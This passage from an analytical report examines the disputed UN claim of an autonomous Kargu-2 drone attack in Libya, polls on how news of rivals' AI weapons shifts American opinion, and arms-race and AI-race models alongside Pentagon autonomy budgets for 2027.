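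The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether Libya had seen a truly autonomous attack. Its paper *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* guessed that the drones could recognise moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not weigh priorities or make legal judgments, and so placed them in a grey zone between automatic and autonomous. That sets a high bar for autonomy, since software can choose and attack a target without understanding the law. The simpler question of whether a person or the software chose the targets in Libya remains unanswered.

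Nasu thought it mattered more whether the drone could recognise a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender than whether it had caused the first death, because the law forbids attacking such soldiers whether a person or a machine selects them.

### The denials

Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, rejected the claim. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said someone was trying to create the impression that Turkish drones hit targets indiscriminately. He said Turkish forces attack only targets they have identified with complete certainty, and that a person also controls the flight to the target, but added that Turkey could deploy the autonomous capability if it wanted to.

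Demir's denial covered only the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, but the panel described weapons used by the Tripoli government's forces, which had Turkish advisers. He did not explain who had set up the drones in Libya, or whether Libyan operators followed Turkish rules. Also, no army can honestly promise complete certainty about every target.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told the Japanese magazine Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the drone strikes, according to The EurAsian Times. This description fits a drone whose operator sees the target and chooses to attack it, but it could also fit an autonomous weapon that the operator sends to search an area and can call off. Cancelling an attack requires a working link to the drone, so his account conflicts with the panel's if the drones flew without one.

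Both denials may be true. STM could have sold a feature that its customers did not trust enough to use, or one that worked less well than advertised. UNIDIR gave little weight to either a contractor's grand claims about AI or a government's assurances that a human is always in control, and found them about equally credible.

### Why a seller wants it both ways

Autonomy helps sell drones because buyers want them to keep working when an enemy jams the radio, and may have few trained pilots. In May 2022 Güleryüz said at least 20 countries were interested in the Kargu. Editorji, an Indian news site, reported this in a story about a drone that attacks "without operator's command", and said the drone had become famous in defence circles because of Libya. The company could benefit from the Libyan claim without confirming it.

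Admitting autonomous use would have been risky for Turkey. Nasu argues that a commander who uses such a drone while knowing that it cannot recognise people who are wounded or surrendering may in effect be ordering that no one be spared, which is a war crime. The panel had described attacks on retreating troops, the people most likely to be wounded or surrendering. Autonomous use is not unlawful in itself, and Nasu thinks a commander could meet the legal requirements by confining the drone to an area without civilians. But Turkey would have had to show that somebody took such precautions. It would also have been admitting that it played a part in breaching the arms embargo.

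STM and the government that owns it were therefore safest saying that the drone could attack by itself but had not done so, and Demir said roughly this. But a government that really had kept humans in control would have said the same.

### Grading the claim

The headline about Libya combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Claim | Highest stage the public evidence supports | What is missing |
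|---|---|---|
| The Kargu-2 can find and attack targets by itself | 3, from STM's publicity | A test record with errors and jamming |
| Turkey sent Kargu-2s to Libya | 5, from the panel's findings and the reported remnants | Delivery records |
| The Tripoli government's forces attacked with them | 6, mainly on the panel's word | Dated footage of an attack |
| The autonomous mode was on | Short of 7, since the panel's sentence is an allegation without published proof | Logs, settings or an operator's account |
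| A drone in that mode killed someone | None, since the panel did not report it | Evidence of a death and of the mode in the same attack |

Nothing made public by late 2026 appears to have filled the gap in the last two rows. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, wrote only that the UN report "alleges" the attack, and noted Demir's denial. He also wrote that a downed drone's flight logs and video might show investigators how it behaved. The lack of any means of receiving commands would be strong evidence that the drone flew autonomously, and the lack of a chip suited to AI would be strong evidence that it could not. The Kargu-2 would be a hard case because STM sells the two modes in one drone, so its radio and processor would be there whichever mode was on.

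Some later press reports place the first use of fully autonomous weapons against people in Ukraine, not Libya. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a test two years earlier. The magazine had helped to spread the Libyan story in 2021, but its new headline implies that the Libyan case does not count. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) likewise said that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people. These reports do not refute the panel. Unlike the Libyan claim, the Ukrainian one has a publicly named source, but it too lacks logs or film. Claiming that the Libyan attack never happened would go as far beyond the evidence as the 2021 headlines did.

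### Turkey's own publicity

TurDef, a Turkish defence news site, presented the foreign coverage as Western media targeting the Kargu-2, but the same article repeated STM's description of a drone that uses machine learning "to select and engage targets" and can work in swarms of 20. TurDef's defence of the company therefore included the claim that the drone could do what the UN described. Demir's complaint about false impressions was fair as a response to headlines that had invented a death, but STM's publicity had made those headlines easier to believe.

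The company's more recent publicity describes a different kind of autonomy. During the IDEF arms fair in Istanbul in July 2025, STM (2025) released a film of six Kargus that, it said, flew in formation autonomously and carried out a coordinated attack on "designated targets". On 20 May 2026, the drones made another swarm attack, this time at night and with live ammunition, during the EFES military exercise near Izmir. STM (2026) called it a global milestone and said people from 50 countries took part in the day's events.

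In both accounts the drones coordinate, so they count as a swarm. But "designated" suggests that people chose the targets beforehand, in which case the Kargus were not acting as autonomous weapons. STM can therefore advertise autonomous flight without claiming the autonomous targeting that drew criticism over Libya. The live attack is better evidence than the film because foreign guests could see whether the drones hit their targets. It is still a stage-three demonstration, since the organisers chose the targets and conditions and no enemy was trying to stop the drones.

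STM also described the Kargu in 2026 as "combat-proven" and in use in 15 countries. "Combat-proven" is plausible as a claim about stage six, since Turkish and foreign forces may have used the drone in fights unrelated to Libya. The phrase gives no information about the autonomous mode, though a buyer who remembers the 2021 headlines may still think it covers that mode.

These statements by Demir, STM and TurDef are about Turkish weapons and their foreign critics. None assesses Greek, Israeli or other rival drones, so they are not evidence that Turkey exaggerates or plays down what its rivals have.

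## Do reports about rivals' weapons change public opinion?

Americans become more willing to build AI weapons when a pollster tells them other countries are doing so. In two national polls, support rose by about 15 percentage points, and experiments have found an increase too. But the pollsters usually said only that a rival was "developing" the weapons, which is often true, so their results measure the effect of news more than exaggeration. Opinion seems to have changed much less over ten years of real warnings.

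### What a leading question can measure

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about leaving lethal targeting decisions to machines. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) reports that 55 percent were opposed and 53 percent supported the new campaign for a ban. Carpenter wanted to test an argument by Human Rights Watch, which had cited the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a weapon.

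Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, published a similar survey in 2016, using a convenience sample that did not represent the whole country. Without any context, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support rose when he gave other respondents a reason to want the weapons, such as protecting American troops. In a 2018 lecture, reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that news of other countries developing them had the same effect, and that people's moral qualms then "go away". That claim is stronger than the one in his article, which called public opposition "contextual". Neither the lecture report nor his written debate with Carpenter gives a figure for the effect of news about rivals.

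Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, that leading questions can get people to say almost anything. In her view, Horowitz had measured when people would set aside their moral views for practical reasons, which a conscience is supposed to resist. He had also offered only arguments in favour of the weapons. She argued that the answers could have been very different if he had described robots going haywire or killing civilians.

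Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he wanted to know how political arguments might change opinion on a subject most people know little about, and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He admitted that he had not tested a version in which the weapons were worse than the alternatives, and expected that such a version would increase opposition.

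Carpenter is right that a prompted answer is poor evidence of what people think is moral. A government that cited one as proof that its voters want autonomous weapons would be misusing it. But Horowitz's method suits studying how claims about rivals affect public opinion, because an official who warns of a rival's weapons also leads the audience. Carpenter's complaint about one-sided prompts still matters, since the public sometimes hears reasons to doubt such a warning.

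### Polls before and after a mention of rivals

In August 2018 researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare. Thirty percent said yes, 39 percent said no and 32 percent were unsure. The researchers then asked whether it should be developed "if we know adversaries already are developing them", and 45 percent said yes and 25 percent said no. The share who were unsure hardly changed, so the shift was mostly from opposition to support. Both questions were about AI for warfare in general, which could include software for planning supplies.

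Gallup asked more specifically about autonomous weapons in a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 adults. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, reported that 39 percent supported American development of such weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025). Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the national commission that had warned about Chinese AI. The project therefore has an interest in the result, but the Brookings poll had found nearly the same shift seven years earlier.

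Both polls seem to have asked the same people both questions. Someone who has just said no and then hears "but what if a rival has them?" can tell that the pollster expects the new fact to matter, and may answer accordingly. Researchers can avoid this with an experiment in which they choose at random who hears about rivals.

Gallup's first question, which didn't mention rivals, got almost the same answers as Horowitz's had nine years earlier. In between, American officials and executives had repeatedly warned about Chinese AI, and drones had come to dominate the war in Ukraine. The samples and wording differed, so the match may be partly chance, but it gives no sign that the warnings had a lasting effect. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports that opposition to military uses of AI rose slightly between a 2018 survey of 1,000 Americans and a 2020 survey that put the same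 questions to another 1,000. This fits Mueller's view that the public ignores most of the threats its leaders warn about.

### The experiment on weapons and cooperation

The most direct test is *AI on the Battlefield* (2025) by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, which studied 2,500 Americans. News that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for these weapons. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. The researchers conclude that worries about security can override people's opposition to weapons they consider taboo.

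Fear doesn't explain the effect of news about allies as easily, since a British or French autonomous weapon is no threat to Americans. Perhaps respondents took an ally's programme as a sign that the weapons were acceptable or effective, or simply did not want to be left behind. If fear is the main reason for support, news about rivals should raise it by much more than news about allies. Otherwise, an ally's announcement of a new weapon could be as useful to an arms maker as a warning about an enemy.

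The experiment suggests that exaggerating a rival's weapons can increase support for a government's own weapons, but it found no drop in support for a treaty limiting them. The two opinions are compatible, since a person who wants autonomous weapons only because a rival is building them has good reason to prefer that neither country had them. A government would therefore have trouble claiming that its voters' fear of a rival forces it to refuse talks. Supporters of a treaty could also ask for limits without first proving that the rival is weak.

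The result is less reassuring about any particular treaty, because people who support cooperation in a survey might feel differently about foreign inspectors on their own bases, or about a rival who might cheat. The experiment might also have missed a small fall in support. If the 2,500 people were split into three equal groups, chance alone could have produced gaps of up to about five points between any two of them. A government that uses public fear to justify buying autonomous weapons will also have more to give up in a later agreement.

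People can also want to develop a weapon without wanting to use it. In a February 2026 poll reported in the *2026 AI Public Opinion Memo* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, only 21 percent of Americans wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Another 49 percent wanted to research them without deploying them. Yet 71 percent agreed that the country should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. Gallup's 53 percent may therefore include many people who don't want the weapons deployed.

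### Accuracy, enemies and attitudes to AI

In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents heard about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, but the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents supported using autonomous weapons more than the others did. The researchers did not tell respondents that the enemy had autonomous weapons, so the study leaves open how Chinese people react to claims about American ones.

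*Algorithmic Aversion*, an earlier study by Rosendorf's group, shows how much accuracy can affect public support for autonomous weapons. The researchers randomly gave 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a UN-backed operation against insurgents, in which a commander could send a remotely controlled or an autonomous drone. Most people disliked the autonomous drone, but support for it rose quickly when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target. Telling them that a commander would be responsible for any mistakes had no such effect. A seller's promise of accuracy, like STM's "minimal collateral damage", may therefore win over more people than a warning about a foreign enemy, though no one has compared the two directly.

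Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, also ran experiments on Americans, but they varied how much autonomy a system had. They measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed drone operators for civilian deaths.

The largest recent survey tested no claims at all. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, had the polling company Ipsos question 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That last use was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom,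 at 3.89. (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.)

People's general opinion of AI was the best predictor of their support for military AI. With other attitudes held equal, each extra point in how beneficial people thought AI was went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness, or readiness to use military force. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but by at most 0.05 points for each point of distrust. At that rate, someone with no trust in Russia would rate military AI only about 0.3 points higher than someone who trusted it completely. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country, including the United States and Taiwan. This doesn't fit well with the idea that fear of China drives Americans' support for military AI, though people can think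 China is ahead without their trust in it changing.

Two other results surprised the researchers. People with more confidence in international rules were slightly more supportive of military AI, which fits the American experiment's finding that people can want both weapons and cooperation. People who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive. They may think their country cannot leave a dangerous technology to its rivals. But they may simply see AI as important, or some may tick high numbers on every question. Researchers cannot determine which explanation is right from a survey taken at one moment.

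The survey left out Russia and Turkey, but older Ipsos polls cover both. Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* reports that 59 percent opposed autonomous weapons in Russia, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports 73 percent in Turkey. Both organisations campaign for a ban. The Russian poll also found 60 percent opposed in China, whereas the two later studies found the Chinese relatively supportive. The studies are years apart and asked about different things, so it's hard to say whether Chinese opinion has changed.

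| Study | Who answered | Does it test a claim about rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, 2016 study | Convenience sample of Americans | Yes, in an experiment |
| Brookings | 2,000 American internet users | Partly, in a follow-up question |
| Vigers and Lall | 3,128 American adults | Partly, in a follow-up question |
| *AI on the Battlefield* | 2,500 Americans | Yes, in an experiment |
| Rosendorf and colleagues | People in four countries | No, it varies the risk of error and the type of enemy |
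| *Algorithmic Aversion* | 999 Americans | No, it varies the risk of error and who is responsible |
| Zwald and colleagues | Representative sample of Americans | No, it varies the degree of autonomy |
| Jungherr and colleagues | 9,000 people in nine countries | No, it measures attitudes |

### From a survey to a purchase

In the experiments, people typically read a sentence or a short story once and answered questions soon afterwards, so it is hard to judge from the results whether the effect would last a week. Many respondents have also heard such claims before. In June 2026, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, a larger share than thought the United States was ahead, according to Pew Research Center (2026). People who already believe this may not react when a researcher tells them that a rival is building AI weapons, so an experiment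 could understate how much the original claims changed opinion.

The studies of rivals also did not show people any counter-claims. Brookings asked people to suppose that "we know" what adversaries are doing, which removes the doubt that surrounds most real reports. Newspaper readers in 2021, by contrast, could learn both that a Turkish drone had hunted people in Libya and that the UN report behind the story had not said it killed anyone.

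A better experiment would tell different groups that the same foreign drone had been advertised, tested under jamming, or used in combat with its autonomous mode on. If support rose equally in every group, a government would gain little by exaggerating the evidence, because accurately reporting an advertisement would work just as well. If support rose more with stronger evidence, exaggeration would gain a government more support. No such study seems to have been published.

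Even a lasting change in opinion might not affect what armed forces buy. Jungherr and colleagues call the public "conditionally permissive", but they did not study how officials respond to public opinion. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems, though not all of them would choose their own targets. Surveys before and after the announcement found that more Americans opposed autonomous weapons than supported them. Ministers can usually buy a weapon without majority demand, as long as few voters object strongly. A claim about a rival may therefore matter most when it reduces strong opposition, and its effect on budgets may depend more on legislators and generals than on the public.

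## Do exaggerated claims drive an arms race?

Exaggerating a rival's weapons can make both sides arm more, and in simple models a modest exaggeration can have a large effect. The evidence that this has happened with military AI is much weaker. American and Chinese leaders have each pointed to the other's progress when asking for money, but much of the progress that alarmed them was real. The largest American budget request for autonomous weapons also came when officials were using milder language about China.

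### Arming out of fear, and failing to arm

A security dilemma arises when one state's effort to make itself safer makes others feel less safe, so they arm in turn. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard definition in 1978. The dilemma can arise even if neither side wants a war. Suppose a country buys attack drones to defend its border. Its neighbour cannot tell what they are for and buys some too, which the first country takes as proof of hostile plans. An exaggerated claim can start the process as easily as a real purchase, and it can come true if the rival responds by building the weapon it was accused of having.

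Fear of a rival's research has helped bring in new weapons before. Germany became interested in poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on it. Gas then made soldiers on both sides suffer more without giving either side a significant military advantage. The example comes from *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) by Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons.

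In the opposing view, understatement is the greater danger when a rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, because a government that plays down the threat may arm too little to deter an attack. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself and may keep the peace. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and both end up no safer, or less safe. Glaser thinks that arming is sometimes the best policy even then, and that restraint or arms control is sometimes better. The same warning can therefore be useful against an aggressor and harmful against a frightened neighbour, and a minister cannot tell which one he faces from an estimate of the rival's drones.

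### What a small exaggeration can do

Between the world wars, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. Each side adds arms in response to the other's stock, sheds some because its own are expensive, and adds a fixed amount for old grievances. If x is one side's arms and y the other's, then

change in x = k·y − a·x + g

and the same holds for y with the letters swapped. Arms stop changing when x = (k/a)·y + g/a. Suppose that k/a is 0.8 and g/a is 10, so that each side arms to 0.8 times what it thinks the other has, plus 10. If both see accurately, both settle at 50, because 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50.

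If each government believes the other has 20 percent more arms than it really has, each arms to 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 times the other's true level, plus 10, and both settle at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.96) = 250. That is five times the level they would reach with accurate estimates, because each side exaggerates weapons that the other built in response to an earlier exaggeration. If the exaggeration is 25 percent, 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so each side tries to match the other's true level and add 10 more, and their arms never settle at any level.

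| What the governments believe | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Both see accurately | 50 | 50 |
| Both overstate by 20 percent | 250 | 250 |
| Both overstate by 25 percent | No stable level | No stable level |
| Both understate by 20 percent | 28 | 28 |
| Only A overstates, by 20 percent | 84 | 78 |
| Only A understates, by 20 percent | 34 | 37 |

When only A exaggerates, B ends up with 78 although it never misjudged anything. B's officials are responding to real weapons and can prove it. A's officials can then cite B's growing arsenal as evidence that they were right to worry.

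This can happen without anyone lying. The analyst in the earlier example guessed that a rival had 100 drones and cautiously reported 125. If ministers on both sides took such reports as best guesses, each would overestimate the other by 25 percent, the point at which this example has no stable level.

The model is an illustration, and its figures depend on the choice of 0.8 for how strongly each side responds to the other's level. If each side armed to only 0.4 times the other's level, a 20 percent exaggeration would raise both from about 17 to about 19. The buildup would also be slow. If the two sides in the main example adjusted once a year, they would need 17 years to get halfway from 50 to 250, which would leave time for better intelligence to correct the error.

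Richardson's equations also fit real military budgets poorly. A country's spending last year usually predicts its spending this year better than a rival's spending does. Because the equations leave out the possibility of an attack, they imply that fewer arms are always better, which believers in deterrence dispute.

Whether arms races lead to war is a separate question, and the findings are mixed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews them. Richardson and the political scientist Michael Wallace found that wars tended to follow rapid arming. Later researchers found that most arms races made war more likely, but that brief bursts of arming and races involving nuclear buildups or bitter rivals did not.

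### When the truth makes things worse

A government that fears losing a race for a new technology may also skimp on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled this choice for two states competing to develop a powerful but dangerous weapon.

Chance gives each state a research capability, somewhere in a range that both know. Each then decides how much to invest in safety, from 0 to 1, and every bit of safety slows it down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. If the two performances are a and b, the first state wins with probability

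e^(m·a) ÷ (e^(m·a) + e^(m·b))

The race's decisiveness, m, is how reliably the better performer wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65 percent chance when m is 6.

The winner deploys the weapon. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, the weapon has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. Each state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe win at 1 minus the enmity between them. With enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe win is worth 0.1.

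The model covers three cases, in which states know both capabilities, only their own, or neither. If states know both and, in the extreme case, the better performer always wins, the leader sets its safety at the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 is completely safe. If it is ahead by 0.45, it runs a 50 percent risk of disaster, and if it is ahead by only 0.09, the risk is 90 percent. The leader neglects safety when its lead is small because a close rival could otherwise overtake it by doing the same.

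Learning a rival's true capability therefore lowers the risk if the two sides are far apart and raises it if they are close. The overall effect depends on decisiveness (m). In the plotted example, openness is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Openness helps most early on, when luck matters a lot, and can do harm in the last stage of a race between bitter enemies.

Correcting an exaggeration can therefore help or harm. Suppose the United States is far ahead in some weapon, but alarming reports persuade it that China is just behind, so it cuts its safety work needlessly. A correction would lead it to restore that work. Suppose instead that China's boasts have convinced American engineers that they can't catch up, so they have slowed down. Telling them that the two countries are nearly level would start them racing. Correcting an understatement can also start a race,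 if a country that thought its lead was safe learns that its rival is close.

These examples don't fit the model exactly. States in the model may lack information, but they never hold false beliefs. Their capabilities are also fixed, whereas a real government that believed a rival was close might hire more engineers. The model assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally, which suits an escaped germ or an uncontrollable AI system. But a drone that attacks the wrong people mostly hurts those nearby, so its owner has less reason to be careful than the model implies, and its rival has less reason to worry about the harm.

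Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. American scientists worked on the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first, and Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, sped up the American satellite programme. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and avoided setting off a race.

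Soviet missile boasts also show that correcting an exaggerated claim may do little to stop the buildup it encouraged. By 1961, when the United States learned that it had overestimated the Soviet force, it had about 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Fear of a missile gap may have helped to start the buildup, but most of the missiles came after the Americans knew they were ahead. The atomic bomb project, begun for fear of a German bomb, likewise continued after Germany was plainly losing.

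### Hidden progress and honest warnings

Rivals who would both prefer to go slowly still need to see what the other is doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that each choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

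In one version of the model, each company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time. If the rival keeps to the pace of safety research, at half of top speed, a company that secretly races for a year gains a lead worth six months of racing. Once the rival notices, it can race too, but it cannot make up the lost time. With one set of illustrative numbers, going slowly together forever is worth 0.40 to each company. Breaking away is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once and 0.42 if it never notices, so restraint lasts only if the rival would notice fairly soon.

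Whether openness between the companies matters depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, no amount of openness will make them hold back. If it is high enough, they can hold back without seeing each other's work. At levels in between, they can hold back only if they can detect cheating quickly, and even then both may race if each expects the other to.

In that middle range, each company holds back as long as the other appears to, and races for ever once it sees a breach. Fudenberg and Koh assume that observations may be late but are always accurate. Governments following the same rule would have to act on reports that may be wrong, and a false report that a rival had started racing could set off a real race. Secrecy makes this more likely, because a rival that has held back cannot easily prove it.

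True statements can also speed up a race. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers an AI laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own model. A public warning helps others protect themselves, but it also gives a competitor a hint that the laboratory has made progress. Ding assumes that advanced laboratories lose more when a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

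In Ding's worked example, 70 percent of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced. Among the laboratories that find one, 18 percent of the advanced ones and 28 percent of the others issue a warning. The competitor knows these rates, so it puts the chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory at exactly 60 percent. That is the lowest chance at which it thinks speeding up is worthwhile, and it speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings.

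The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. Larger rewards for reporting would produce more warnings but also make the competitor speed up more often, and beyond a certain point they would raise the risk. A confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem works much better. When laboratories have both channels, the competitor speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and accident risk falls more than six times as much as it does with public warnings alone.

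Ding's laboratories warn of real dangers in their own systems. A defence ministry whose drone software kept attacking the wrong targets would face a similar choice about whether to disclose the fault. Publishing it could save lives in other armies, but rivals would also learn that the ministry had software advanced enough to choose targets.

Some evidence suggests that hints alone can spur competitors. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. Ding is more cautious about the effect of Anthropic's April 2026 warning that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI widened access to its own cybersecurity programme soon afterwards, but public records cannot show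 whether the warning changed its plans.

### Is there an arms race in military AI?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argued that the competition over military AI was not an arms race, though he thought it was dangerous. He used Wallace's definition, in which two countries of similar strength both increase military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grew about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while in an arms race it would grow more than 10 percent and might reach 25. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

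In an interview with Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the budget and called the contest an "adoption competition". On this view, learning to use AI matters more than having the best AI, just as working out what tanks were for once mattered more than having the best tanks.

The Pentagon's request for 2027 is well above 1 percent. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, gives a total of $1,450 billion. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, $58.5 billion of this, or about 4 percent, was for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" to be built over several years.

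Another $54.6 billion was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests and develops autonomous systems. If the two sums do not overlap, they make up nearly 8 percent of the request. But some of the drone money would presumably pay for airframes, motors and explosives.

The drone money was only a request, and most of it depended on an unusual procedure. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that just $1 billion of the $54.6 billion for DAWG was in the regular budget. The Pentagon hoped to get the rest through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Senators who oversee spending were already doubtful in June, according to *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026).

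In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion in one-time money (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The Senate's bill, still a draft in mid-November, would move nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into regular funding (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). That leaves most of the $350 billion that the Pentagon wanted as one-time money without a source. Scharre's 1 percent was therefore a fair description of spending when he gave it, but it no longer describes what the Pentagon wants.

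If Congress granted the Pentagon's whole request, its budget would grow by 42 percent in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is far above Wallace's threshold, but his definition of an arms race requires abnormal growth on both sides. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is fast but not enough to meet his definition. Outsiders think China spends more than it announces, so its true growth is uncertain.

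AI's share of a defence budget may also be the wrong measure. Private companies pay for most AI research, and an army can adopt their models cheaply. Scharre treats this private spending as evidence against the "arms race" label, because most of it is not for weapons. Someone who thinks commercial models will decide the next war could draw the opposite conclusion. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, notes that there are so many AI statistics that a clever selection can support almost any story about who is ahead.

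A contest over adoption can still go badly if fear of a rival makes armies skip tests. In an order quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Hegseth said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment (AI not quite doing what people intend). Emery-Xu and colleagues model this trade-off between speed and safety, and a minister who overrates the rival will get the balance wrong.

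Besides competition with rivals, schedules and funding deadlines can lead developers to rush. In 2000 an American V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed, killing 19 people. Its developers had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic problem that caused the crash. Investigators blamed pressure to keep to the schedule, and the programme's manager spoke of a funding deadline.

### Did American money follow claims about China?

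American spending only partly followed the loudest warnings about China, which is limited support for the idea that alarm drove it. In 2021 the national commission on AI asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, but over the next three years the Pentagon's requests only a little more than doubled.

The Replicator programme is a better test, because the Pentagon announced it in 2023 to counter China's well-documented advantage in numbers. According to Defense One (2026), the programme was struggling by 2025, with no permanent home in the Pentagon, no steady funding and criticism from Congress over its slow progress. The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and gave its work to DAWG, which received $225.9 million for 2026. The programme got little lasting funding even though the concern about China was well founded.

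The request for 2027 was about 240 times as large. By then the administration was speaking about China more gently. Earlier claims about China may have helped make the increase possible, but they cannot easily explain its timing.

Congress gave several reasons for its spending plans. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first in a list of increasingly aligned adversaries, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also cites low munitions stocks, slow purchases of new technology and a failure to learn quickly enough from modern battlefields, problems that American operations in 2026 had exposed. The statement is meant to win votes, so it does not prove what motivated the senators. Still, if they had thought fear of China would win enough votes, they would have had little need to give the other reasons.

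Industrial policy was another motive. The Pentagon's request for one-time money included $113.1 billion for the defence industry, more than the $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy. Its overview links the industrial money to Trump's plans to revive American manufacturing and bring industries back from abroad. A government with that aim has reason to pay American factories to make drones regardless of what China is building.

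The technology had also become easier to buy. Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that the money for drones and defences against them would go into existing systems, and that developers could now produce new capabilities within weeks. Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, indicated in June that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its cheap drones if Congress refused the extra money. Officials willing to cut their own service's older weapons probably believe in the new ones for reasons besides the budget.

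### Did China's programme answer America's?

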